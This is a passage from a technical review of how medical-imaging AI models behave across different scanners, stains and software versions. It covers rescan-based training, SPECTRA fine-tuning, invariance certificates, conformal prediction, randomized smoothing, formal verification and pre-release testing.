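With rates of 10% and 40%, this is 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091. If the features are perfectly invariant, d_Z is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.046. This bound is much weaker than the 0.30 from the direct argument, but that argument as given covers only perfect invariance.

When the disease rates are equal across machines, the bound is zero, though other causes of error remain. A developer can therefore avoid the forced errors by using adversarial training data in which the same proportion of each machine's patients are sick. The developer can instead match the features across machines separately for sick and healthy patients, which requires images with diagnoses from every machine.

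Paired rescans avoid the problem because the same patients appear on both machines. They also make it possible to train the model to match each specimen's features across machines instead of matching the overall distributions. If two hospitals with different disease rates later use the model, its features can still reflect that difference.

### Training on paired rescans

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used rescans to train models that predict an EGFR gene mutation from lung cancer slides. Their dataset had 323 specimens scanned on six scanners. Their method, ScanGen, adds a small network between a frozen encoder and the classifier. One part of its loss makes the features of the same specimen more similar across scanners. Another makes the features of different specimens from the same scanner less similar, so that the features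 do not all become the same.

The researchers measured how much each specimen's score varied between scanners, relative to its average score. ScanGen reduced this variation by 8% to 69%, depending on the encoder. The AUC for the mutation rose by 0.011 to 0.034 with all five encoders, although chance could explain gains this small in a test on 224 specimens. The measure of variation can also fall because average scores have moved further from zero, even if scores differ between scanners as much as before.

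Henriksen and colleagues also used rescans to train the classifier while leaving the encoder unchanged. They added one loss that compares features and another that penalizes any difference between a slide's final scores on two scanners. In the test on lymph node spread described earlier, the share of patients who got the same answer on both scanners rose from 80% to 97% for models using the Virchow2 encoder. Their AUC also rose, from 0.63 to 0.73, so the models were not just putting every patient in the same class.

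Most of the gain in consistency came from the loss on the final scores. Too much weight on consistency again reduced accuracy, and the best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task. A developer would probably have to tune this weight for each product. Both scanners in the lymph node test had also supplied training images, so the result does not show what would happen on a third scanner.

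### How SPECTRA works

Henriksen's method and ScanGen must be retrained for each medical task. SPECTRA, which *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced in November 2026, instead adjusts the encoder, so any later classifier can benefit. Its training requires no diagnoses and uses images from PLISM, the collection that shows the same 16,278 tissue locations under 91 conditions, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven slide scanners.

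At every training step, the software picks two conditions and 900 locations. It takes a tile from the first condition and compares its features with those of all 900 tiles from the second. One of these shows the same location, and the encoder has to make it the closest match. The loss is:

loss = −ln [ exp(c₊ / 0.07) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / 0.07) ]

Here cⱼ is the cosine similarity between the first tile and candidate *j*, and c₊ is the similarity to the correct match. Suppose there are three candidates, with similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.7 and 0.5 for the others. The expression in brackets is 0.80 and the loss is 0.23. Raising the match to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.06. Training therefore pulls the matching tiles together and pushes the first tile away from the other candidates.

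All the candidates have the same scanner and stain, so recognizing either does not help the model pick the right answer. However, the loss does not directly penalize every trace of the scanner. A trace that shifts all of one scanner's tiles equally raises every similarity by about the same amount, and this increase cancels out in the loss. The loss still penalizes such a trace indirectly, because the features have a fixed total length and the trace uses up some of it.

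The researchers applied SPECTRA to seven encoders, training small added components that had less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder. They measured the PathoROB robustness index, which is higher when neighboring images share a tissue class but not a hospital. They also trained simple classifiers on each encoder's features and measured the classifiers' calibration error in percentage points.

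| Encoder | Robustness index before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

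The index rose by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. They did not use the average AUC across 38 slide classification tasks for that decision, and it also rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

Calibration got worse for four encoders, and for three of them the change was larger than the variation between training runs. Much of the decline came from two small breast cancer datasets. On one of these, with only 132 test images, the calibration error with UNI2-h rose from 8.4 to 23.4 points even though classification improved.

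Accuracy also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons on a set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, by an average of 5 points. The Atlas gives each combination of hospital and cancer type its own code, so traces of the source can help a classifier guess the cancer. SPECTRA may have lowered accuracy by removing this shortcut or by removing useful biological information, and the experiment doesn't show which.

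To test SPECTRA on new equipment, the researchers left two scanners (the GT450 and S210) and three stains out of training. That left 50 conditions for training and 41 for testing. Each of the seven encoders had to find the matching tile among 256 candidates. Across scanners, their success rates rose from 75–98% to more than 99%. Across stains, they rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

The tissue locations were the same in training and testing, so this test does not show how well the encoder matches new tissue. The scanners were not always new either. In 30 of the 73 pairs of conditions that differed only in the scanner, both scanners had supplied training images and only the stain was new. The two new scanners were also closely related to scanners in the training data. The GT450 is a Leica machine, like the AT2, and the S210 is one of several Hamamatsu NanoZoomers. A scanner from another manufacturer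 would be a harder test.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) had reported similar results in July, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Their method raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. In the part of the test that used slides from five Dutch hospitals outside the fine-tuning data, the index rose from 0.019 to 0.702 for Phikon-v2, but only from 0.011 to 0.244 for its predecessor, Phikon. Although these hospitals were new to the encoders, their scanner models may not have been. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, yet calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders. According to the SPECTRA researchers, the July paper still did not describe its training method or data as of September.

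### Does more training data solve the problem?

Filiot and colleagues say that larger and more diverse training collections make encoders more robust, even without special training. Henriksen and colleagues dispute this, because models built on large encoders still gave different answers for the same slide on different scanners. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both positions in *HERO*, which compares their encoder of the same name with others on PathoROB and PLISM. The last column of the table shows how often the matching tile from another scanner was among the ten closest.

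| Encoder | Slides used in training | Robustness index (PathoROB) | Match found on another scanner (PLISM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 | 6% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 | 53% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 | 59% |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.757 | 50% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.861 | 61% |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 | 79% |

Apart from HERO, the robustness index rises steadily with the number of training slides. Performance on the rescans follows that number less closely. UNI2-h did slightly worse than UNI despite having 3.5 times as many slides, and Virchow2 did hardly better than Prov-GigaPath despite having 18 times as many. Thiringer and colleagues likewise found Virchow2 at least as sensitive to the scanner as its smaller predecessor. Training on more slides may help an encoder recognize tissue from different hospitals without making its features for one slide stable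 between scanners.

HERO scored highest on both tests, though it was trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. Those slides came from one laboratory and only three types of scanner, so HERO's robustness can't have come from training on images from many machines. Li and colleagues balanced the training images so that common kinds of tissue did not dominate, and they randomly varied the strength of the stains. They did not isolate the effect of either choice or of the network's design.

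Other encoders also depart from the trend. Midnight-12k was trained on only about 12,000 slides but has the same robustness index as UNI2-h. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* tested ten encoders on images from new hospitals and scanners. Hibou-L, which was trained on more than a million slides, was one of the two that lost the most accuracy, while Virchow2 and UNI2-h lost the least.

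More data therefore seems to help on average, but it is an inefficient and unreliable way to make a model robust. SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's index to 0.836 in 200 training steps, using images of a single set of tissue samples. That is close to the score of Virchow2, which was trained on about 50 times as many slides as Phikon-v2.

### Machines that were not in the training data

The benchmark of ten encoders also shows that tests on familiar sources can mislead. The encoders classified tissue types more accurately when training and test images came from the same mix of hospitals and scanners than when the test images came from new sources. Their accuracy at deciding whether a slide contained a tumor held up better, staying high on new sources.

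A more direct test is to train on all the sources but one, then test on the one left out. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, summarizes a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six training algorithms this way. Fish, which favors network changes that help on all the training sources at once, was the best at grading prostate cancer on MRI. Its average AUC on the left-out sources was 0.678, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training. Accuracy was still lower than on familiar sources.

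Specialized training does not always beat simpler corrections. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) reports that models classified breast density significantly better on two outside collections with histogram matching, applied only to the breast, than with two kinds of specialized training. One, MixStyle, mixes the style of different images inside the network. The other alters the images' frequencies, much like the method that helped Ryu and colleagues with tissue slides.

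The task is harder still when all the training images come from one source, because the developer has no real examples of how machines differ. Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) found in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* that leading methods for this situation failed to carry over from one image collection to another when detecting diabetic eye disease. A network that also used expert knowledge of the disease did better.

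A large number of images can make training data seem more varied than they are. SPECTRA's training data contain more than 800,000 tiles from only five scanners. Carloni and colleagues tested how many scanners ScanGen needed by training it on two to six scanners and testing it on all six. Training on three reduced the variation in scores by 27%, and the benefit leveled off at five. The choice of scanners also mattered, as the least helpful combinations often included the two similar Leica machines. But a model trained on five scanners had only one new scanner in its test, so the leveling off does not show that five would be enough for a seventh scanner with different optics or processing software.

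## What could a certificate of invariance guarantee about equipment nobody has tested?

Training a model on several scanners may make it more stable on a new one, but a hospital with an untested scanner would want a guarantee. An invariance certificate is a guarantee that a model's output or error stays within a given margin over a given set of configurations. Its value depends on what has to stay the same and which configurations the set includes.

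### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

Let *G* be the set of configurations that the certificate covers. As before, *g*(*s*) is the image that configuration *g* makes of scene *s*, and *f* is the model's score.

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Same score | For every scene and any two configurations *g* and *h* in *G*, f(g(s)) and f(h(s)) differ by at most ε |
| Same decision | For every scene, f(g(s)) and f(h(s)) fall on the same side of the decision threshold |
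| Bounded error rates | On every configuration in *G*, sensitivity and specificity are at most *m* points below those on a reference machine |
| Good average | Averaged over *G*, sensitivity and specificity are at most *m* points below those on a reference machine |

The margin ε can't be zero, because detector noise makes even two images from the same machine differ. With any margin above zero, people near the threshold can get different answers. In the earlier example, healthy people's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold was 1.28. If scores can move by 0.1, about 3.5% of healthy people are close enough to the threshold for their answer to change.

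A model that makes the same decision about a case whichever machine took the image has the same error rates on every machine, but equal error rates don't guarantee the same decisions. In the earlier example, the model was right about 80 photographs in 100 on each phone, yet its decisions could differ between phones for 40 of them. Averaging across configurations loses even more information. If specificity is 90% on 19 configurations and 50% on one, the average is still 88%.

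A model that gives every image the same score would satisfy the first two claims, so a useful certificate also has to include the model's accuracy on at least one configuration. If the model's decisions never change from one configuration to another, that accuracy applies to all of them.

### Why passing tests can't cover all equipment

Suppose a model performs well on every configuration the developer tests. A second model could give exactly the same scores on those configurations and wrong answers on all others, and no test on the original configurations could tell the two apart. Bender and Henriksen found that networks can almost perfectly identify which machine produced an image, so the second model is possible in practice.

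Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this by accident. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two models differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type absent from that data. AUC also varied more between such models on the fifth camera type than on the standard test set.

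If *G* includes every conceivable pipeline, no useful model can satisfy the two strongest claims. On a machine so noisy that tiny calcium specks disappear, the model has to give the same answer for women with and without the specks, even though it tells the two groups apart on a better machine.

A certificate has to limit the equipment it covers. A developer can list the allowed configurations, sample them from a defined population, or describe mathematically how they may differ.

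### Listing the allowed configurations

With a list, the developer tests each configuration separately, and the software rejects images from any other. This requires no assumption about untested equipment, but the list can be long. Kheiron used data from 200 women with confirmed cancer to set its threshold in Scotland. If each of the 36 combinations of machine model and software version in Mackenzie's UK audit needed as many, the developer would have to find 7,200 such women.

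Some settings also vary continuously. The dose settings on Siemens machines in the audit ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. Testing at 80%, 100% and 150% does not prove that the model works at 120% unless the developer can show that its behavior changes smoothly between the tested settings.

A long list of certified configurations can include several that passed by mistake. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsuitable configuration. If a developer tests many candidates, 20 of which are unsuitable, and lists those that pass, the list will include about one unsuitable configuration. If the developer instead issues a certificate only when every candidate passes, the chance of wrongly issuing it is at most 5%, but a single unsuitable configuration can block the whole certificate.

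The list also goes out of date when a manufacturer releases an update. The software then has to reject the new images until someone tests them, assuming it can recognize the new version from the image header.

### Treating configurations as a random sample

Alternatively, the developer can define a population of configurations, draw some at random and estimate how many in the whole population would fail. Here a configuration fails if the model's error rates on it fall outside the margin. If a share *q* of the population fails, the chance that *n* independent random draws all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

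q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Configurations tested, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five successes are weak evidence, because five random draws would all pass about 5% of the time even if 45% of configurations failed. If one configuration fails, the developer would need to test 93 instead of 59 to keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%.

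Testing more patients on the same five scanners makes the verdict on each scanner more reliable, but it does not change the bound, because the sample still contains only five scanners. The number of scanners also limits how precisely a study can estimate an average. Suppose specificity has a mean of 90% across configurations and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how precisely different studies would estimate that mean.

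| Configurations | Healthy women per configuration | Standard error of average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 20,000 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.7 points |

The second study has 100 times as many women as the first but is hardly more precise. The third has the same number of women as the first, spread over ten times as many configurations.

The formula also requires the draws to be independent, and devices of the same model usually aren't, because they share a detector design and often the software. Suppose a developer tests 59 machines that run five software versions between them. If all machines with the same version pass or fail together, the bound rises from 5% to 45%. In Scotland, for example, Mia's recall rate jumped on every machine whose upgrade the researchers could observe. Hardware differences between devices of one model make them partly independent,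 so the right bound usually lies between these two figures.

The developer must also decide whether to count combinations or machines. In the UK audit, Fujifilm machines accounted for 7 of the 36 combinations but only 7 of the 498 machines, so a random sample of combinations would include them far more often than a random sample of machines. A bound on the share of failing machines could therefore be low even if every Fujifilm machine failed. Developers often test at the hospitals that agree to take part, which does not give a random sample of either combinations or machines.

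A sample of existing machines cannot include future software. Before the Scottish upgrade, none of the region's five machines ran version 1.8, so no sample of them could have included it. A manufacturer can move a whole fleet to a new version within months, and the share of machines on which the AI fails could then go from 0% to 100%. A developer could treat past updates as a sample of future ones, but manufacturers change their processing for particular reasons, and the next update may be a bigger change than any before it.

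### Conformal prediction for a new machine

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each prediction instead of to the model as a whole. The software reports a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose a model estimates the percentage of dense tissue in a breast. The developer measures its errors on a separate set of calibration cases. If 95% of the errors are 8 percentage points or less, the software reports its estimate plus or minus 8 points, with a small correction for the number of cases.

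Standard conformal prediction assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A patient on a new machine is not exchangeable with earlier patients, because images from the same machine resemble each other. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) makes the weaker assumption that groups of cases are exchangeable with one another, and that the cases within each group are too. Here each group would be the cases from one configuration.

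With *K* calibration groups, the method gives each a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its cases. It assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to the new group and treats that group's errors as infinitely large because they are unknown. The margin is the smallest error that has at least 95% of the total weight at or below it.

A new group has a 1 in K + 1 chance of being the worst of all, where K is the number of groups with known errors. With 18 groups, this chance is more than 5%. The known errors have only 18/19 of the weight, or 94.7%, so the margin is infinite, and software making a yes-or-no diagnosis would have to answer "cancer or no cancer" for everyone. With 19 groups, the known errors have exactly 95% of the weight, and the margin equals the largest error in any of them.

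The exact minimum depends on the method. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed several.

| Method | Groups needed for a useful 95% guarantee |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' weighting | 19, besides those used to train the model |
| One random case from each group, with a prediction model | 20 |
| One random case from each group, without a prediction model | 39 |
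| Many random selections, with a prediction model | 40 |
| Separate ranges within and between groups ("double conformal") | 79, each with at least 79 cases |

Dunn and colleagues also describe a method that can be used with any number of groups, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without limit. In their simulations with few groups, its ranges didn't contain the right answer often enough.

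The ranges are wide when the number of groups is only just over the minimum. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that the method must aim above its nominal level to make up for the unknown group. A 95% guarantee requires a margin that covers 98.8% of the weighted calibration errors with 25 groups, and 96% with 100 groups. The paired pathology collections described earlier have far too few scanners, at five to seven each. HACA3+, by contrast, had MRI scans from 132 scanners.

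The 95% is also an average over groups, so the guarantee would hold even if the ranges were right for every patient on 19 machines out of 20 and wrong for every patient on the twentieth. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops a stronger version. With a probability of at least 95%, for example, its ranges contain the right answer for at least 95% of the cases in a new group. The method finds the margin that each calibration group would have needed, then takes a high percentile of those margins, so it too needs at least 19 calibration groups. But the paper also shows that no such method can give a useful guarantee for each particular group, so a hospital can't turn either guarantee into one about its own machine.

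The method of Mallick and colleagues uses some of the new machine's first cases to adjust the prediction to that machine and the rest to help set the margin. The outcomes of these cases must be known, which can take years in cancer screening, and the guarantee no longer covers the machine's first patients. The method also still assumes that the new machine is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is not true of a machine that differs from them because it runs the latest software.

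### Smoothing over a range of settings

The third approach describes the equipment's effect with a few parameters, such as blur or contrast, and proves that the model's answer stays the same throughout a range of values. Randomized smoothing does this by voting. In its basic form, the software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and reports the most common answer. That answer can't change under any alteration smaller than:

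r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, as given in *Position* (2025), σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. The winning answer's share of the votes is at least p_A, and the runner-up's is at most p_B. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values.

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, *r* is 0.64, which is tiny compared with the changes equipment makes to an image. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, brightening the whole image by 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 256-step scale, already reaches 0.64.

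Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, randomized the setting instead of the pixels. To protect against changes in brightness, their software makes each copy brighter or darker by a random amount. If a new machine makes the original image brighter by *b*, the random amounts center on *b* instead of 0, but the two sets of copies still overlap. In the worst case, the winning answer's share of the vote falls to:

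Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − b / σ)

With p_A = 90%, σ = 0.4 and b = 0.4, the share is Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, which is above 50%, so the answer stays the same. The share falls to 50% only when b reaches 0.51, about half the full brightness range.

The researchers tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee covers the whole range. The last column shows how an ordinary model did when the researchers searched the range for the most damaging change.

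| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Ordinary model, most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, position, brightness and contrast | Squared radius up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% | 4.0% |

These are large gains, but protecting a model lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs by an amount that depends on the change. The ordinary model was right on 74.4% of these photographs, the model protected against brightness changes on 72.2% and the one protected against blur on 59.2%. Certifying one photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Each guarantee comes from a sample of random copies, so it could be wrong, and the researchers set the chance of that at 0.1%.

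Certifying against several changes at once is much harder, as the last row shows. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of only 20% for a combination of small changes in position, blur, brightness and contrast. *GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to defocus, zoom blur and pixelation, but with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes, because applying two such changes in a row is not equivalent to applying a single change of the same kind.

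### Proving it from the network's arithmetic

Formal verification calculates what the network can output for every value in a range. For the earlier model with an edge-strength threshold of 2.5, the software could prove that the model flags a tumor with an edge strength of 6 on any machine that keeps at least half of that strength. If a machine could keep as little as 40%, the edge strength could fall to 2.4, and the software would find this counterexample.

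In a real network, such bounds quickly become too loose. If *x* is between 0 and 1, bounding each term of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Verification software therefore uses tighter bounds and splits the range into smaller pieces until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) applied this to differences between real sensors. The Israeli company Elbit Systems has an airborne system that looks for wildfires with infrared sensors. From far away, a new fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its signal over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Even sensors of the same model spread it slightly differently because of small manufacturing variations.

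The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that describes this blur and had checked it in the laboratory. The researchers trained a small network to imitate the function and placed this network in front of the detector. They then used the software to try to prove that the detector would recognize a fire throughout the allowed range of four quantities: the amount of blur, the fire's brightness, and its horizontal and vertical position within a pixel. Each proof covered one background image.

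| Result | Background images |
|---|---|
| Proved that the detector always recognizes the fire | 548 |
| Found a combination where it misses the fire | 212 |
| No answer within four hours | 1,251 |

The detector had only about 92,000 parameters, and its input was two frames of 25 × 25 pixels. Checking a simpler case, in which only the fire's brightness varied, took less than five minutes per image. For 877 of the 2,011 images, a brighter fire could lower the detector's score. Developers can use both kinds of counterexample to find where the model needs improvement.

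The proofs are incomplete because the researchers checked the imitation of the blur function on test examples but did not prove it accurate for every value. They also kept the exact ranges of blur and brightness confidential, so a customer can't tell from the paper whether a particular sensor falls within them.

Larger networks are harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that the leading tools now compete on. One network has 138 million parameters, but its tests change individual pixel values, in anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Two others are vision transformers, the design behind many foundation models, but they have only two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on small photographs. Their tests let each pixel value change by up to 1/255 of its range.

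*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a test closer to equipment effects, in which images had smooth, uneven shading, a common artifact in MRI. The VeriNet team proposed the test and represented the shading with 16 parameters. However, the network classified small photographs, not medical scans.

According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), randomized smoothing has so far worked better than exact verification on large models and datasets. Researchers have begun to use certification in medical imaging, but often against threats other than untested equipment. For instance, *CalCErt* (2026) certifies a classifier's calibration against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker chooses to mislead the model.

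### From blur and brightness to a manufacturer's software

These proofs apply to a new machine only if its images differ from the reference machine's in the way the parameters describe. Real processing software is more complicated and may change different parts of a breast by different amounts. The proofs also simplify brightness, because Li and colleagues let pixel values go above the maximum or below the minimum, while a real image file cuts them off and loses detail.

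A developer could image the same object on both machines, find the blur, brightness and contrast changes that best explain the difference, and measure what is left over. Some of the guarantees in *TSS* allow for a leftover difference, but only up to a size of 0.05. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a difference of that size typically changes each value by about a thirtieth of one step on the 256-step scale. A different sharpening filter would probably leave a difference many times larger.

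Protection against the listed changes also carries over only partly to other changes. Li and colleagues took their model protected against blur, shifts, and changes in brightness and contrast, and tested it on photographs with about 20 kinds of severe corruption, including fog and frost. It was right 21.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model and 25.7% for a model trained with a method that offers no guarantee.

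A guarantee against blur starts from a particular image and covers only blurrier versions of it. A hospital whose new machine produces blurrier images doesn't have the sharp originals. If it certified its own images, it would learn that further blur wouldn't change the answer, but not whether the original machine would have led to the same answer. The developer can certify a set of sharp test images in advance, but that supports a claim about error rates, not about each future patient's result.

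Choosing the right parameters and ranges therefore requires knowing what the equipment does. Refaeli and colleagues got the blur function from a manufacturer. In UK mammography, Mackenzie and colleagues often found the processing identified only by an unexplained code. Without the manufacturer's help, a developer can still prove that a model tolerates a certain amount of blur, but not that the next software version will stay within that amount.

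### A certificate at another institution

*TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower guarantee called certified dismissal. Its model picks out mammograms that seem so clearly free of cancer that no radiologist needs to read them. The certificate is a 99% upper confidence bound on the share of women with cancer among those dismissed. The bound uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives 1 − 0.01^(1/n) if none of *n* dismissed women has cancer and a higher value if some do.

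The researchers trained the model on images from the United States and Australia, then applied it to 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, all imaged on one model of GE machine. They did not retrain the model, but they chose new thresholds using a fifth of the Canadian cases, whose diagnoses they knew. They then tested these thresholds on the other 4,797 cases, 119 of which had cancer.

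| Target sensitivity | Model | Cases dismissed | Upper bound on cancer among those dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Standard training | Missed the target | – |
| 98% | TRUST | 12.95% | 1.06% |
| 95% | Standard training | 13.55% | 1.77% |
| 95% | TRUST | 19.87% | 1.37% |

TRUST's advantage over standard training therefore held in a new population. A model trained on the Canadian images did even better, dismissing 19.74% of cases at the 98% target with an upper bound of 0.70%.

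However, Shafie and colleagues do not report how the original thresholds would have performed on the new equipment. They set new ones because scores can be distributed differently at another institution. The new thresholds depended on only 30 women with cancer. To reach 98% on so few, the threshold had to be low enough to keep all 30, so the lowest-scoring cancer effectively determined it.

The upper bound of 1.06% also has to be compared with how common cancer is. In the Canadian test cases, 2.5% of women had cancer, so the dismissed group had a clearly lower risk. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer in only about 0.5% to 0.6% of women. In a population like that, a program could dismiss women at random and still keep the true share of dismissed women with cancer below 1.06%.

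The certificate covers the women whom the AI dismissed in this test, assuming that their outcomes are independent. Shafie and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of future clinical safety. The sample of equipment is much smaller, because all the Canadian images came from one machine model. Even if that machine model were drawn at random from all those in use, one success would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than 95% of machine models fail.

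## Which tests can be run before release, and what does each show?

Shafie and colleagues could test their thresholds in Canada because they had thousands of local mammograms with known diagnoses. Before release, a developer rarely has such data for every configuration its customers use, so it has to combine several less direct tests.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
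| Leaving out a manufacturer or software version | Failure on a whole class of equipment | Whether the equipment or the patients caused it | Retraining the model for each group |
| Rescanning specimens or volunteers | Changes in individual results | Differences in local patients and preparation | Access to every machine |
| Imaging a phantom | Effects of dose, noise and sharpness | How processing treats real tissue | A phantom and machine time |
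| Reprocessing raw data | Effects of processing software | Effects of the detector and dose | Raw files and the manufacturer's software |
| Simulating changes | Sensitivity to blur, noise or contrast | Anything the simulation leaves out | Computing time |
| Probing for machine identity | Traces of the machine in the model's features | Whether the model uses them | Computing time |
| Silent run at a hospital | A shift in the share of patients flagged | Missed disease, until diagnoses arrive | Installation and weeks of waiting |

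### Leaving equipment out of training

The developer removes one manufacturer's images from the training data, retrains the model, sets a threshold on the remaining images and tests the model on the removed images. The developer then repeats this for each of the other manufacturers. Setting the threshold on the removed images would hide the kind of shift that occurred in Scotland.

Training a model without one manufacturer's images and then testing it on those images requires no new data, but it tests the training method, not the product. The model on sale is normally trained on images from all the manufacturers, so its accuracy on a new manufacturer's images remains unmeasured. Some loss on outside data is normal. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarizes a review in which 81% of deep learning algorithms for radiology did worse on outside data than on internal data, and 24% lost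 at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A developer can leave out a software version in the same way. The comparison is often cleaner, because the patients before and after an update usually come from the same area. It makes sense to leave out the newest version, since customers will move to newer software.

Developers can also sort their test results by the settings in the image headers, without retraining the model. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports this kind of analysis for 28,278 screening mammograms. When X-ray exposure was one standard deviation higher, the specificity of a combined AI model was 4.5% lower, while the radiologists' specificity did not clearly change. Stronger breast compression was associated with slightly lower specificity for the radiologists but not for the AI. The researchers adjusted for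 several clinical factors, but some of these associations may still come from differences between the women. Even so, the results suggest that developers can't rely on radiologists to notice which settings will reduce a model's performance.

### Rescans and phantoms

A paired rescan shows whether individual patients get different answers on different machines. For slides, the work is manageable. Ryu and colleagues needed 240 scans to image 48 slides on five scanners, and scanning Carloni and colleagues' 323 specimens on six scanners takes 1,938. Volunteers can travel between MRI or ultrasound machines, but usually only a few do. If they are all healthy, their scans can reveal false alarms but not missed disease.

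The developer should also repeat some scans on the same machine, because scores vary even when nothing changes. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues measured this variation in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026), using a breast phantom containing an artificial tumor. On a Siemens machine, they took five images of it at each of many combinations of voltage, exposure and X-ray spectrum. The commercial product Transpara then gave the tumor a suspicion score from 1 to 100.

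At the settings that the machine's automatic exposure control chose, the five scores ranged from 33 to 56, with a standard deviation of 9, even though nobody had changed the settings between exposures. The researchers could not tell whether this spread came from the AI or from something in the experiment. Scores were low at very low doses, where the product sometimes missed the tumor. With the machine's usual X-ray spectrum, they leveled off as the dose rose.

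With that much variation, five exposures on each of two machines would give a standard error of √(2 × 9² / 5) ≈ 5.7 points for the difference in average score, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Fifty exposures on each machine would reduce this to 1.8 points, and taking that many is feasible because a phantom can receive any amount of radiation.

Phantoms are less useful for testing processing software, which may treat plastic differently from tissue. Alström and colleagues did not vary the processing, so their results don't show how large this problem is. One artificial tumor also can't show how many real cancers a model would miss.

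### Processing the same exposure several times

If a hospital keeps its "for processing" images, the developer can process each one with several versions of the manufacturer's software and compare the model's scores. The breast, dose and detector stay the same, and no woman needs a second X-ray. If the Scottish upgrade changed the scores through its image processing, this test could have revealed the jump before any clinic installed the new version.

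The developer usually has to ask hospitals to start saving these raw files, and also needs the manufacturer's software with every preset that customers use. Another vendor's software can show how sensitive the model is to processing in general. But vendors design their software for particular detectors, so the processed images may not resemble those from any customer's machine.

### Simulated changes

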